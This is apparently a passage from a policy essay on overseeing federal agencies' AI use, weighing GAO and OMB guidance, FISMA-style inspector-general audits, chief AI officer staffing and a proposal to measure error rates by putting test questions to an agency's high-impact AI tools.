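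GAO reported in March 2026 that OMB's AI guidance gave direction on only two of the ten challenges experts had identified in protecting privacy when using AI. It suggested that OMB update the guidance or use an existing forum, such as the Chief AI Officer Council, to help agencies exchange good practices. OMB did not comment on the draft report. The same forum could also handle reports of faulty models.

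Inspectors general could also test AI each year, as they do security. For security, they already use a common list of measures, which had 20 core and five supplemental measures for fiscal year 2026, according to Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026). Adding AI to that list would be convenient, but a problem such as a false deadline doesn't fit well in an evaluation of information security, so a separate short audit would be a better fit. The Small Business Administration's inspector general has already looked into AI without a new law.

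A clause making AI oversight someone's primary duty would need more care, because a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time executive. Requiring only large agencies to have a full-time deputy seems better.

The objection to all this is that it would produce paperwork, and the history of FISMA supports that concern. According to FEDweek, agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the measures they report aren't useful. OMB dropped the 2021 logging rule partly because agencies were storing vast amounts of data "without clear utility". A chief AI officer with three staff could easily spend the year proving that the benefits agency has a monitoring plan and have no time to read the answers.

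Copying the whole security program would probably do that. FISMA requires agencies to test the controls of every system in the inventory at least once a year. The same rule for AI would take the benefits agency's three staff about five months of every year.

But the objection is mostly about what agencies have to report. Agencies will tend to answer yes if they are only asked whether monitoring exists. An inspector could instead pick two of the agency's seven high-impact uses and put 300 questions to each. Grading the answers would take about 20 hours, not counting the time to write the questions. The agency would have to provide an account and a claims specialist for a few days. It would get two error rates from someone with no stake in the tools, which is more information than all nine safeguard fields in the AI inventory provide.
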